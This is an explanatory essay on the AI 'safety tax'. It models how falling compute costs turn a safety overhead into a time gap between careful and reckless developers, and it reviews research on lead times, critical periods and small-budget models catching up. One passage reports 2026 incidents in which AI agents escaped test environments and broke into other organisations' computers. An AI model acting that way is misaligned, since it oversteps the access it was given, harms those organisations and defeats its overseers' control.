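# How falling compute costs turn a safety overhead into a time gap between careful and reckless AI developers

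## Turning a safety overhead into months

Building an AI system safely costs more than building it without precautions. The extra money pays for testing, monitoring, training the system to behave as its developers intend, and sometimes a larger system to make up for abilities lost to the precautions. Researchers call this extra cost the alignment tax, or safety tax.

The cost of building a system with any given set of abilities also falls from year to year, which turns the extra cost of safety precautions into a delay. A developer who takes the precautions has to wait a little longer to afford the system than a developer with the same money who skips them. We call the first developer careful and the second reckless, whatever their motives, and we call the time between them the safety gap. People disagree about whether cheaper computing makes the gap shorter, longer or simply less important.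 We start with the arithmetic because some of that disagreement depends on it.

### What a model costs, and why the cost falls

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Engineers call the arithmetic this requires "compute" and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute is a large part of the cost of an advanced model, alongside salaries and data.

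The largest model in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic, had 52 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens, or word fragments. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, which gives about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP for this model. If a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP, an illustrative round number, the compute would cost about $1.2 million.

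That bill can shrink in two ways. Chip makers can improve price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. If it doubles, the same training run costs $600,000. Researchers can also improve algorithmic efficiency, so that a model reaches the same level of performance with less compute. If a better method then halves the number of operations, the cost drops to $300,000. Because these gains multiply, their continuous yearly rates add. If hardware alone lowers the cost at a rate h and algorithms alone at a rate a, the cost of the capability falls at g = h + a. This works like compound interest in reverse, so after t years the original cost is multiplied by exp(−gt). A cost that halves every year has g = ln 2, or about 0.69.

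All of this concerns a *fixed* capability. Frontier developers can spend more each year even as compute gets cheaper, because they build bigger models. The newest abilities can therefore get more expensive, and g describes only the falling price of last year's abilities.

### The alignment tax

The idea began as a claim about time. In February 2017 (the date given in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax*), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that aligning an advanced AI system adds significant development time. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources, one hurrying but careful and the other cutting every corner. He argued that the careful project would take longer by at least 50% or two years, whichever was less.

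Paul Christiano gave the idea its name in a 2019 talk, published as a transcript in 2020, and credited it to Yudkowsky. He described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", a wording preserved in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*. In his view, it arises from a tension between making an AI robustly try to do what its user wants and making it competent. The *alignment tax* entry summarises the talk as offering two responses. People can find ways to pay the tax, by persuading developers one at a time or by arranging for groups of them to pay together, or they can reduce it by making safe methods about as good as unsafe ones.

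Askell and colleagues defined the tax as lost performance and measured it by comparing models' scores on test problems with and without a prompt they had written. The prompt contained fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. On two sets of Python programming problems, the small models did worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On a language test called Lambada, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size. But a prompt is about the lightest precaution a developer can take, and Askell and colleagues warned that heavier ones might reduce performance.

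The tax can be delay, expense or weaker performance, and *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* gives a reason why developers resist all three. Before anything has gone wrong, the danger of losing to a faster rival seems more vivid than the harm the precautions would prevent, and the precautions may turn out to have been unnecessary.

Calculations with the tax need a common unit, and Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* converts lost performance into compute. Suppose an aligned model scores below its unaligned counterpart, but catches up if it generates two answers to every question and keeps the better one. It now needs twice the compute per question, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of the questions and one on the rest, the average is 1.3 runs per question and the tax is 30%. (Leike's essay gives 40% for this last case because it counts the original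 run as part of the extra.) Leike applied the conversion to running a finished model, but it also works for training, where the tax is the extra compute the careful developer needs to recover the lost score.

The essay treats two other taxes separately. Development taxes cover researchers' time, compute and pay for the people who supply feedback, and are already measured in money. Time-to-deployment taxes are the calendar time that alignment work takes once the basic model exists. That work took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, and Leike thought the team could get a pretty good result within three months once it could reuse its code and data.

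The safety overhead, k, is the cost of building a system safely divided by the cost of building it without precautions, counting everything that has a price. A k of 1.5 means that building safely costs 50% more. Yudkowsky's 50% compares lengths of time instead. Taking 50% longer on a four-year project adds two years, whereas a 50% higher cost can mean a much shorter delay.

### From a multiple to a delay

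How much shorter depends on how fast costs fall. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes cost-competitiveness from date-competitiveness. A system is cost-competitive if it costs no more than its rivals to build or run, and date-competitive if its makers can finish it about as soon as rivals finish theirs. Kokotajlo gave no formula for converting a difference in cost into a difference in date. The formula below and the worked figures that follow it are arithmetic from stated assumptions, not published results.

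Let the unsafe build cost c₀ today. After t years it costs

c₀ · exp(−gt)

and the safe build costs k times as much:

k · c₀ · exp(−gt).

A developer has a budget B, too small for either build today. The unsafe build comes within reach when c₀ · exp(−gt) = B. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives

t(unsafe) = ln(c₀/B) / g.

For the safe build the starting cost is k·c₀, so

t(safe) = ln(k·c₀/B) / g = ln(c₀/B)/g + ln(k)/g.

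Subtract the earlier date from the later, and the term with c₀ and B in it cancels. What remains is the safety gap:

**T = ln(k) / g.**

An example in dollars shows how the developer's budget cancels out of the time gap. Suppose the unsafe build costs $100 million today, the safe one costs $150 million, and costs halve every year. A developer with $25 million can afford the unsafe build in two years. The safe build has to fall to a sixth of its current cost, which takes 2.58 years, so the gap is 0.58 years, or seven months. A developer with only $1 million waits 6.64 years for the unsafe build and 7.23 for the safe one. The gap is again seven months, because a smaller budget delays both builds by the same amount.

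On any given day, some budgets are large enough for the unsafe build but too small for the safe one. Today these budgets range from $100 million to $150 million, and a year from now they will range from $50 million to $75 million. As the range falls, each budget stays within it for seven months.

The formula is simpler with the halving time in place of g. The gap equals the halving time multiplied by the number of halvings needed to reduce k to 1. An overhead of 2 takes one halving, and an overhead of 4 takes two.

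| Safety overhead (k) | Gap if costs halve every 24 months | Every 12 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.8 months |
| 1.5 | 14 months | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| 2 | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 80 months | 40 months | 20 months |

The halving times in the table are examples; the measured rates come later. If costs halve twice as fast, every gap is half as long. Halving the overhead shortens the gap by one halving time, however large the overhead was. With costs halving yearly, research that cuts a tenfold overhead to fivefold shortens the careful developer's delay by twelve months, the same as research that eliminates a twofold overhead.

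The formula does not count the calendar time that safety work takes. If the careful developer can pay for the safe build seven months late, and then needs three months of alignment work that the reckless developer skips, the safe system arrives ten months behind. Cheaper compute does not directly shorten the alignment work.

Whether a gap of some months matters depends on what happens during it. Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in which a single AI system improves so fast, and becomes so cheap to run, that whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage. In that scenario, a project loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build, even if the system is twice as capable and half the price. A 21% overhead produces a 100-day gap if costs halve every year, as does a 46% overhead if they halve every six months. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI systems take over the economy gradually, over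 decades, and it mostly doesn't matter when any one of them arrives. Cost and performance decide the outcome instead, so a delay doesn't capture the disadvantage of a careful developer who pays k times as much.

### When the rate of decline changes

If costs fall at a varying rate, the formula needs a more general form. The gap opens when the budget first covers the unsafe build. The safe build then costs k times the budget, so the gap ends once costs have fallen by a factor of k. Equivalently, the integral of the rate of decline, g(t), over the gap equals ln(k).

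Suppose k is 2 and costs have been halving every year, so the careful developer expects a gap of twelve months. Six months in, the decline speeds up to a halving every six months. The remaining half of the halving then takes three months, and the gap lasts nine months in all. If the decline had instead slowed to a halving every two years, the remaining half would have taken twelve months and the gap would have lasted eighteen. If costs had stopped falling, the gap would never have closed unless the careful developer found more money.

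If the price of compute falls at a steady rate, the time gap stays constant. A faster fall shortens the gap, but a low price alone does not. In the example of the $100 million build with $50 million of extra safety cost, ten years of yearly halvings reduce the safety cost to about $49,000, which a small firm could afford. The gap is still seven months, because the budgets for which it matters have shrunk in the same proportion. Anyone who argues that compute will become so cheap that the overhead stops mattering must also assume something else, perhaps that careful developers will have money to spare or that the overhead will fall as a share of the build cost.

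### What the formula takes for granted

The main views disagree about premises of that kind. The derivation gives both developers the same budget, but in practice a careful developer may be much richer than a reckless one, and a budget k times as large closes the gap completely. If k is 1.5, a careful company with $150 million can afford the safe build on the same day that a reckless one with $100 million can afford the unsafe build. With more than $150 million, the careful company can afford its build first. People who expect the richest developers to stay ahead rely on this budget advantage. Those who worry about small budgets ask what happens later, when poorer developers can also afford to build.

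The derivation also treats k as a fixed multiple, the same for every system and developer. But in *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) lets the tax vary with the capability of the technology. The post *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* would limit expensive precautions to the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model developers who choose how to split their spending between safety and performance.

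Finally, the conversion into months assumes that costs fall at the same rate for both developers. Costs fall faster for a company that keeps its best algorithms secret than for its rivals. A reckless developer who can download and alter a finished model may never have to pay for the original training run.

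## The view that the richest developers stay ahead and gain time to prepare

If careful developers are much richer than reckless ones, they can cover the safety overhead and still build first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) make the fullest argument that the richest developers will stay ahead however cheap compute becomes, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, which was published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on AI in 2025. They argue that falling costs eventually bring each capability within reach of poorer developers, but that the richest get there first, which gives the rest of society time to prepare.

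### Why cheaper compute does not erase a lead

Their model turns money into performance in two steps. Price-performance, written fₕ, converts the i dollars a developer spends on training into operations, and algorithmic efficiency, written fₐ, converts those operations into performance, p:

p = fₐ(fₕ(i)).

Both functions improve over time, so the same i yields a higher p each year, provided the developer has enough training data. Performance here means something researchers can measure directly, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word. Pilz and colleagues distinguish it from capabilities, which are the tasks a model can do in the real world. Performance rises smoothly, while a capability such as solving coding problems may appear suddenly.

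Falling costs then have two effects. Under the access effect, any given level of performance takes less money to reach. Under the performance effect, any given sum of money reaches a higher level. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and only $5, for the same accuracy, in 2021. A student with $5 gained access to the 2017 classifier, but a company that still had $1,000 to spend could now train something better. (The two effects come from a 2020 paper by Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe, who applied them to savings in training data.)

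To show the effects together, Pilz and colleagues consider three actors with fixed budgets, none of which can at first train a model with an unspecified "Capability X". The actors are a large compute investor that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a company that can afford a significant training run but doesn't try to lead, and an individual. As costs fall, the large investor reaches Capability X first, then the company, then the individual. Meanwhile, the large investor's models keep improving. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's version for policy readers, has the large investor already at a more dangerous Capability Y by the time the company reaches X.

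The conclusion that the richest developers stay ahead follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. If everyone uses the same hardware and algorithms, and budgets never change, the richest developer has the best AI model. Pilz and colleagues say their curves are only conceptual and make no claim about slopes, so the model doesn't determine how long a lead lasts. They also relax the assumptions to consider leaders that raise their spending faster than others, keep their best algorithms secret and sometimes design their own chips, all of which widen the lead. But the model also assumes that developers can use only what they train themselves, and a leader loses its lead if its AI model's parameters are published or stolen.

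### The critical period

Some of the capabilities that the leaders reach first may be dangerous. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of models that could exploit security flaws, help design biological weapons or evade human control. They use the term "critical period" for the time between when a leader discovers such a capability and when it spreads to malicious or irresponsible actors.

Most of the recommendations concern how to use this lead time. Leading developers should test their models thoroughly, because otherwise a dangerous capability may go unnoticed until the public, including attackers, has the model. They should report what they find to governments, which can then tighten control of the other things an attacker needs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Governments can also pay leading developers to build defences. For example, a leading developer's model might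 find software vulnerabilities before others can exploit them with weaker models.

Other recommendations would lengthen the period. Pilz and colleagues want leading developers to give trusted researchers controlled access to a model instead of publishing its parameters. They also suggest that cloud companies check who their customers are and shut down harmful models. Heim and Pilz add that governments may sometimes be right to "buy time" by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

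Heim also co-wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which makes a broader case for preparation. It argues that controlling which AI systems people build, and how those systems spread, becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. It urges governments to complement such controls with measures that reduce the harm once a capability has spread.

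In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls much the same interval the adaptation buffer. She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous AI out of malicious hands by tracking chips, locking down model parameters and building safeguards into models. Toner's objection rests on the access effect. A government can monitor the frontier by watching a few enormous computing clusters, but keeping one *fixed* capability from terrorists is harder because that capability gets cheaper to build every year. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of the metal.

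Toner treats restriction as a way to delay the spread of a capability, and wants society to use the delay to prepare defences, many of them unrelated to AI. Her examples include stockpiles of protective equipment, broad-spectrum antivirals and help for the operators of critical infrastructure. In her view, developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying when a capability becomes widely available, as they already do by keeping their newest models private. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier. She defines the buffer as starting once people can clearly see a capability coming, which may be before any model has it, so good forecasting can give society more time than the leader's head start alone.

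Toner cautions that if AI advances very fast, several threats may arrive together and the buffers may be too short. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, writing that humanity has long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than itself.

Recent measurements suggest that the buffer can be very short. Toner wrote that a task needing a world-class computing cluster often runs on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months since January 2026. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives a lag of six to seven months. But these figures count models that well-funded companies train and then give away. A poorer developer who had to train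 an equivalent model alone could take much longer.

### What a careful leader has left

How much longer depends on the difference in budgets, and a careful leader spends part of that difference on safety. Pilz and colleagues don't include a safety overhead in their model or give a formula for the lead. The calculation below is again arithmetic from stated assumptions, using the same cost curve.

Give the careful leader a budget L and the reckless rival a smaller budget R. The leader has to wait until the safe build costs L, and the rival until the unsafe build costs R:

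t(leader) = ln(k·c₀/L) / g

t(rival) = ln(c₀/R) / g.

Subtracting the first date from the second gives the leader's head start:

**Lead = [ln(L/R) − ln(k)] / g.**

Suppose the leader has $1 billion, the rival has $100 million, and k is 2. When the leader can first afford the safe build, the unsafe build costs $500 million. The rival has to wait for the cost of the unsafe build to fall fivefold. If g is 0.4, so that costs halve about every 21 months, the wait is 4.0 years. If g is 1.5, so that they halve about every five and a half months, the wait is 1.1 years. Without the precautions, the leader would have been ahead by 5.8 years in the first case and 1.5 years in the second, so taking them uses up 30% of the lead in both cases.

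The next figures keep k at 2 and vary the difference in budgets. A minus sign means that the reckless rival builds first.

| Leader's budget divided by rival's | Lead at g = 0.4 | Lead at g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −9 months | −2 months |
| 3.5 | 17 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 48 months | 13 months |
| 100 | 117 months | 31 months |

A careful leader loses first place only if k is larger than the ratio of its budget to its rival's. If the rival has a tenth of the leader's money, precautions would have to make the system more than ten times as expensive for the leader to fall behind. The view's greatest strength is that a leader with a large enough budget advantage can stay ahead even if safety is expensive.

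The rate of cost decline, g, does not affect who comes first, because it divides the whole expression. It changes only the time between the two dates. A faster decline shortens that gap, which helps a careful developer who trails an equally funded reckless one but hurts a careful developer who leads a poorer one. At any rate of decline, the leader in the example can still buy five times as much compute as its rival after paying for safety, so its model should be the better of the two on any given day. Because of this performance effect, Pilz and colleagues can expect leaders to stay ahead even while the critical period gets shorter.

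A current dispute over the United States and China concerns the same trade. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US has about nine times China's AI compute, and that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a comparable Chinese lab. Parrack argues that this advantage would allow the US to practice "pacing", which means deliberately running frontier research below full speed while continuing to put AI to use. For instance, the US could spend twice what China does on AI research, let its lead grow, and devote the rest of its advantage to safety and security.

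If compute stands in for budget, the American lab keeps its lead as long as k stays below 3.5. But researchers can't run everything in parallel, and Parrack estimates that the 3.5-fold compute advantage may make research only about 1.9 times faster.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) disagrees with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about how much time safety needs. Lifland reads Amodei as thinking that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks this would take *many years* of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down together. The formula can't settle this disagreement because it leaves out the calendar time that safety work takes.

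### How fast frontier budgets are growing

The discussion so far has assumed fixed budgets, but real budgets are growing. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, found that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

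Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill was about $9.9 billion, nearly five times that of a year earlier and 58% of revenue, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business report on the company's filing with the US securities regulator. OpenAI's bill is larger. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

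This is much faster than the growth estimates available to Pilz and colleagues. They cited one in which large investors were doubling their spending on training every two years.

But spending overstates the growth in compute. Anthropic's third-quarter bill includes $5 billion for short-term capacity, which TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) describes as much more expensive than the same capacity under multi-year contracts. The bill also covers all of the company's compute and infrastructure, only part of which is for training new models.

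The effect on a careful leader depends on whether its rivals' budgets grow too. Once the leader has built, the rival's wait ends when falling costs meet the rival's rising budget. If that budget grows at a continuous rate r, the lead becomes

[ln(L/R) − ln(k)] / (g + r),

with L and R taken on the day the leader builds. Take the tenfold leader again, with k at 2 and g at 1.5. If the rival's budget triples every year, the lead falls from 13 months to about 7. If the leader's budget triples and the rival's stands still, then a year later the ratio is 30 to 1, and the lead on the next new capability is 22 months.

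The facts seem to lie between these two cases. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, but the industry is growing quickly too. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Much of that capacity goes to other large companies, so the industry total is weak evidence about developers with small budgets, who are the rivals in the example.

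Pilz and colleagues expect leading developers to keep multiplying their spending by three or four every year only for a limited time. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that money is unlikely to be the *immediate* obstacle. According to Caijing, the company has already signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion.

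### When being first is not enough

Being ahead helps with defence only if better models make better defences, and Pilz and colleagues describe several situations in which they don't.

One is a performance ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing from a larger model at this task. At a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so smaller developers catch up. The leader then lacks a better model to use against a poorer rival, though the ceiling doesn't bring forward the date when that rival gets a dangerous capability. The leader would still have more compute and could run more copies of an equally good model, which Pilz and colleagues think may preserve much of the advantage.

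A worse case is a capability that favours attack. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one. The leader's better AI then helps little, and people have to use the critical period to prepare in other ways, such as Toner's stockpiles or controls on laboratory supplies. If those also fall short, Pilz and colleagues think that governments may have to restrict the capability itself, and should prepare the means to do so in advance.

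People disagree about whether hacking belongs in this category. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and can check their own software before releasing it. Saxe wants developers to release strong cybersecurity models widely, with monitoring, so that defenders can use them. That would also give attackers the capability sooner, and Saxe's case depends on defenders adopting it faster than attackers do.

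Some dangerous models may also be small, specialised and so cheap to train that the richest companies have no lead. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that tools of this kind could help someone develop biological weapons, though they expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

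A leader can't safely defend anybody with a model that no one can control. Pilz and colleagues also concede that the gap between leaders and others could narrow if leaders put safety ahead of new capabilities, an effect represented by the ln(k) term in the formula. If a leader recognises the danger and stops, other developers can still continue. With a lead of 13 months, it can pause for 13 months before the rival can build the same system without the precautions. Pilz and colleagues conclude that a long pause would probably need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and might still fail.

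### When the leader is barely ahead, or reckless

A tenfold advantage is a reasonable guess for a frontier company against a small one, but the frontier companies are much closer to each other. OpenAI told investors that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4, a ratio of about 1.36 (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). That estimate is of a competitor, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* describes Anthropic as almost certainly well behind OpenAI that year. The same analysis puts Google DeepMind between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's chips. Because that range is so wide, Epoch AI could not say with confidence whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more.

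When companies are this close, a modest overhead determines which one is first. With a budget ratio of 1.36 and a k of 1.5, a careful leader comes second, three months behind if g is 0.4 and a little over three weeks behind if g is 1.5. Such a short delay may not matter much for safety in itself, but it may well matter to the company's executives, who have to decide whether to take the precautions while a competitor is about to overtake them.

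In the model, the richest developer need not be careful. If it is reckless, its larger budget and its lower costs both put it ahead, so ln(k) adds to the lead instead of reducing it. With ten times the money of its most careful rival, and k at 2, it builds the system two years earlier at g = 1.5 and seven and a half years earlier at g = 0.4. The dangerous system then exists, without precautions, well before any careful developer could have built a safe one. The critical period begins only when the leader has the capability, so there is no such period before the dangerous system exists.

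Events in 2026 give some reason to worry about this. Parrack lists incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. The incidents show that the company lacked reliable control over its agents despite its large budget, though they don't prove that it skipped precautions it could have afforded. Pilz and colleagues themselves doubt that commercial incentives will always push the leaders to deal with the gravest risks. They want governments to scrutinise how the largest developers train and release their models, and to have the power to intervene quickly when a model causes harm.

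## The view that small budgets catch up

Pilz and colleagues expect the richest developers to keep the best models because, at any given time, more money buys better performance. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) accept that, but think the extra performance will shrink until it hardly matters. They argue that "meek" models, which are trained or run on a small budget, will approach the performance of the best ones even if the largest companies keep multiplying their spending every year.

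### Why the difference in performance rises and then falls

Their measure of performance is loss, a language model's average error in predicting the next token of a text. Lower loss is better. When developers divide their compute well between the size of the model and the amount of training data, loss follows a smooth curve:

L(C) = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is training compute in FLOP. No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, since nobody can predict human writing perfectly. Compute reduces only the first term, the reducible loss, and does so slowly because the exponent is small. Ten times the compute cuts it by 30%, and halving it takes nearly 90 times.

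Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who both start with $1,000, which buys 10²⁰ FLOP at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. One never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. The other represents the frontier and multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. (This is the fivefold yearly growth in the compute of large training runs between 2010 and 2022, divided by the yearly improvement in hardware.) For both developers, cheaper hardware multiplies the compute a dollar buys by 1.4 each year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective. Effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by these algorithmic gains, grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year for the fixed-budget developer and 3.92 × 3.57 = 14.0 a year for the frontier developer.

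After t years the difference in loss is

ΔL = 0.85 · [3.92^(−0.155t) − 14.0^(−0.155t)],

where 0.85 is the reducible loss that both start with. In the first year the frontier developer's reducible loss falls to 0.56 and the other's to 0.69, so the difference opens quickly. But the frontier developer soon has little loss left to remove. A fourteenfold increase in effective compute then gains it less than a fourfold increase gains the developer who is further behind. The difference peaks when both are improving by the same amount per year. Setting the derivative to zero gives the date:

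t(peak) = ln[ln(14.0) / ln(3.92)] / (0.155 · ln 3.57).

The two logarithms inside the bracket are 2.64 and 1.37. Their ratio is 1.93, whose logarithm is 0.658. The denominator is 0.155 × 1.27, or 0.197, so the peak comes after 3.3 years. (Murray, in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, an article from MIT's business school, puts it at roughly five years, which doesn't match the published equation.)

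The time to the peak is measured from the date when the small budget was enough for a frontier model. A budget of $1,000 was enough in 2017, so its peak falls around 2020. GPT-2 cost OpenAI $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, so the peak for a budget of that size falls in the early to mid-2020s.

The result is sensitive to the exponent, and an older estimate of 0.057 delays the peak to about ten years. Updating the growth factors matters less. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that frontier training compute is still growing fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49, and with those values the peak stays at 3.3 years. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the loss difference barely changes if frontier investment stops growing after five years, because by then the extra spending was reducing the loss so little.

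### From loss to benchmarks and prices

Few people care about loss for its own sake, so Gundlach and colleagues translated it into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in subjects from law to religion. Scores follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls. The two developers' scores therefore start close together, move far apart while the frontier developer climbs the steep part of the curve, and converge near the top. If a task requires two or five correct answers in a row, the frontier developer's advantage lasts longer.

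They also calculated how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the loss difference, which gives 13 tokens at the peak and about 80 after fifteen years. The models become harder to tell apart, but 80 tokens is still only a short paragraph. A human reader would need much more text than an ideal observer.

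Small budgets catch up much faster when they are spent on running models that somebody else trained, which is what most people do. Gundlach and colleagues consider a user who can spend one cent per million tokens. They assume that the price of running a model of given quality falls ninefold a year, the slowest of the estimates they had, so the same cent runs an effectively nine times larger model each year. The training compute behind a well-trained model grows roughly with the square of its size, because larger models are also trained on more data. On these assumptions, the effective compute behind the best model the user can run grows by 9² × 2.8, or about 227 times a year, against 14 times at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that this counts some algorithmic progress twice. Even without the factor of 2.8, the user gains on the frontier until they can afford to run the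 best model in existence. They still depend on somebody else to train that model and make it available.

The evidence that small budgets catch up is stronger for running models than for training them. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens with the best models at any price, and found that their scores on a harder version of MMLU had moved much closer together. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best available 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

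Gundlach and colleagues had no figures on training budgets, so they used parameter counts as a rough substitute. They call the result inconclusive. The gap between small models and the best ones looks constant or growing. That could still fit their training model, because models with seven billion parameters were at the frontier around 2023, which would put the gap's peak around 2027. But the gap in their price comparison was widest in 2023 and 2024, which the training model doesn't predict.

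GPT-2 is a rare case where the training cost is known both for the original model and for a recent equivalent. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who puts the cost of OpenAI's original training run at about $43,000 in 2019 and can now beat the model's score for about $73. That reduction took about seven years, whereas 3.92-fold yearly progress would have achieved it in 4.7. One old model is weak evidence, but it suggests that small budgets may catch up more slowly than Gundlach and colleagues assume.

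### Convergence depends on the measure

A follow-up paper from the same group, with Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson among its co-authors, limits the claim. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) kept the two developers and asked on which measures of performance they converge.

Let P(C) be any measure that changes smoothly with effective compute and never falls as compute rises. Fogelson and colleagues call it meek if

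P(bᵗ · C₀) − P(aᵗ · C₀) → 0 as t grows,

for any growth factors b > a > 1 and any starting compute C₀. Otherwise they call it mighty. They prove that every measure with an upper bound is meek, since both developers climb towards the same ceiling. An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, so that P(C) / log log C goes to zero. (This second result requires well-behaved growth: the slope of P against log log C must eventually only rise or only fall.)

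The double logarithm comes from exponential growth. The logarithms of the two developers' effective compute are straight lines with slopes ln 14.0 and ln 3.92, so the gap between them keeps growing. Their ratio settles at 1.93, so taking a second logarithm leaves a constant gap of ln 1.93, about 0.66. A measure that grows like log log C therefore keeps a fixed gap, and only a measure that grows more slowly closes it. Log log C already grows very slowly, rising from 3.8 to 4.5 as compute rises from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP. On almost any unbounded measure that people would want to use in practice, the fixed-budget developer never catches up.

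Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers who use AI coding agents. One has to check the agent's work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible between checks. The agent's success rate can't exceed 100%, so this engineer will eventually notice little difference between a frontier model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can finish with a tolerable error rate. Task length has no upper limit, so this engineer keeps benefiting from larger models.

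Both preferences can rest on the same ability. If a task takes many steps and each has a small chance of error, the length of task an agent can finish is roughly inversely proportional to that chance. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step raises accuracy on each step by less than a percentage point, but lets the agent finish tasks about ten times longer.

Fogelson and colleagues quantified the contrast using measurements from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that the best models complete half the time, and had found that this length doubles about every seven months. Fogelson and colleagues imagined a developer who could match GPT-4 at its release in March 2023 and never raised its budget. By their published formulas, five years after GPT-4's release the frontier model succeeds at 87% of four-hour tasks and the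 fixed-budget model at 41%. Between year five and year ten, the difference in success rate on these tasks falls from 47 percentage points to 8, while the difference in the length of task that each model completes half the time grows from about 35 hours to about 14,000. Fogelson and colleagues present the curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

The same problem affects measures of safety. A benchmark may record how often a model misbehaves, which can't go below zero, while the harm done by each incident grows as models become more capable. Fogelson and colleagues suggest multiplying the misbehaviour rate by the harm per incident to get expected harm, which can rise without limit even while misbehaviour becomes rarer. Suppose a reckless developer's model misbehaves on 2% of tasks and a careful developer's on 1%. Some years later the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, but each incident does a hundred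 times as much harm. The difference in expected harm has grown tenfold, but anyone who looked only at the benchmark would conclude that precautions had stopped mattering, because the difference in scores has shrunk to a tenth of what it was.

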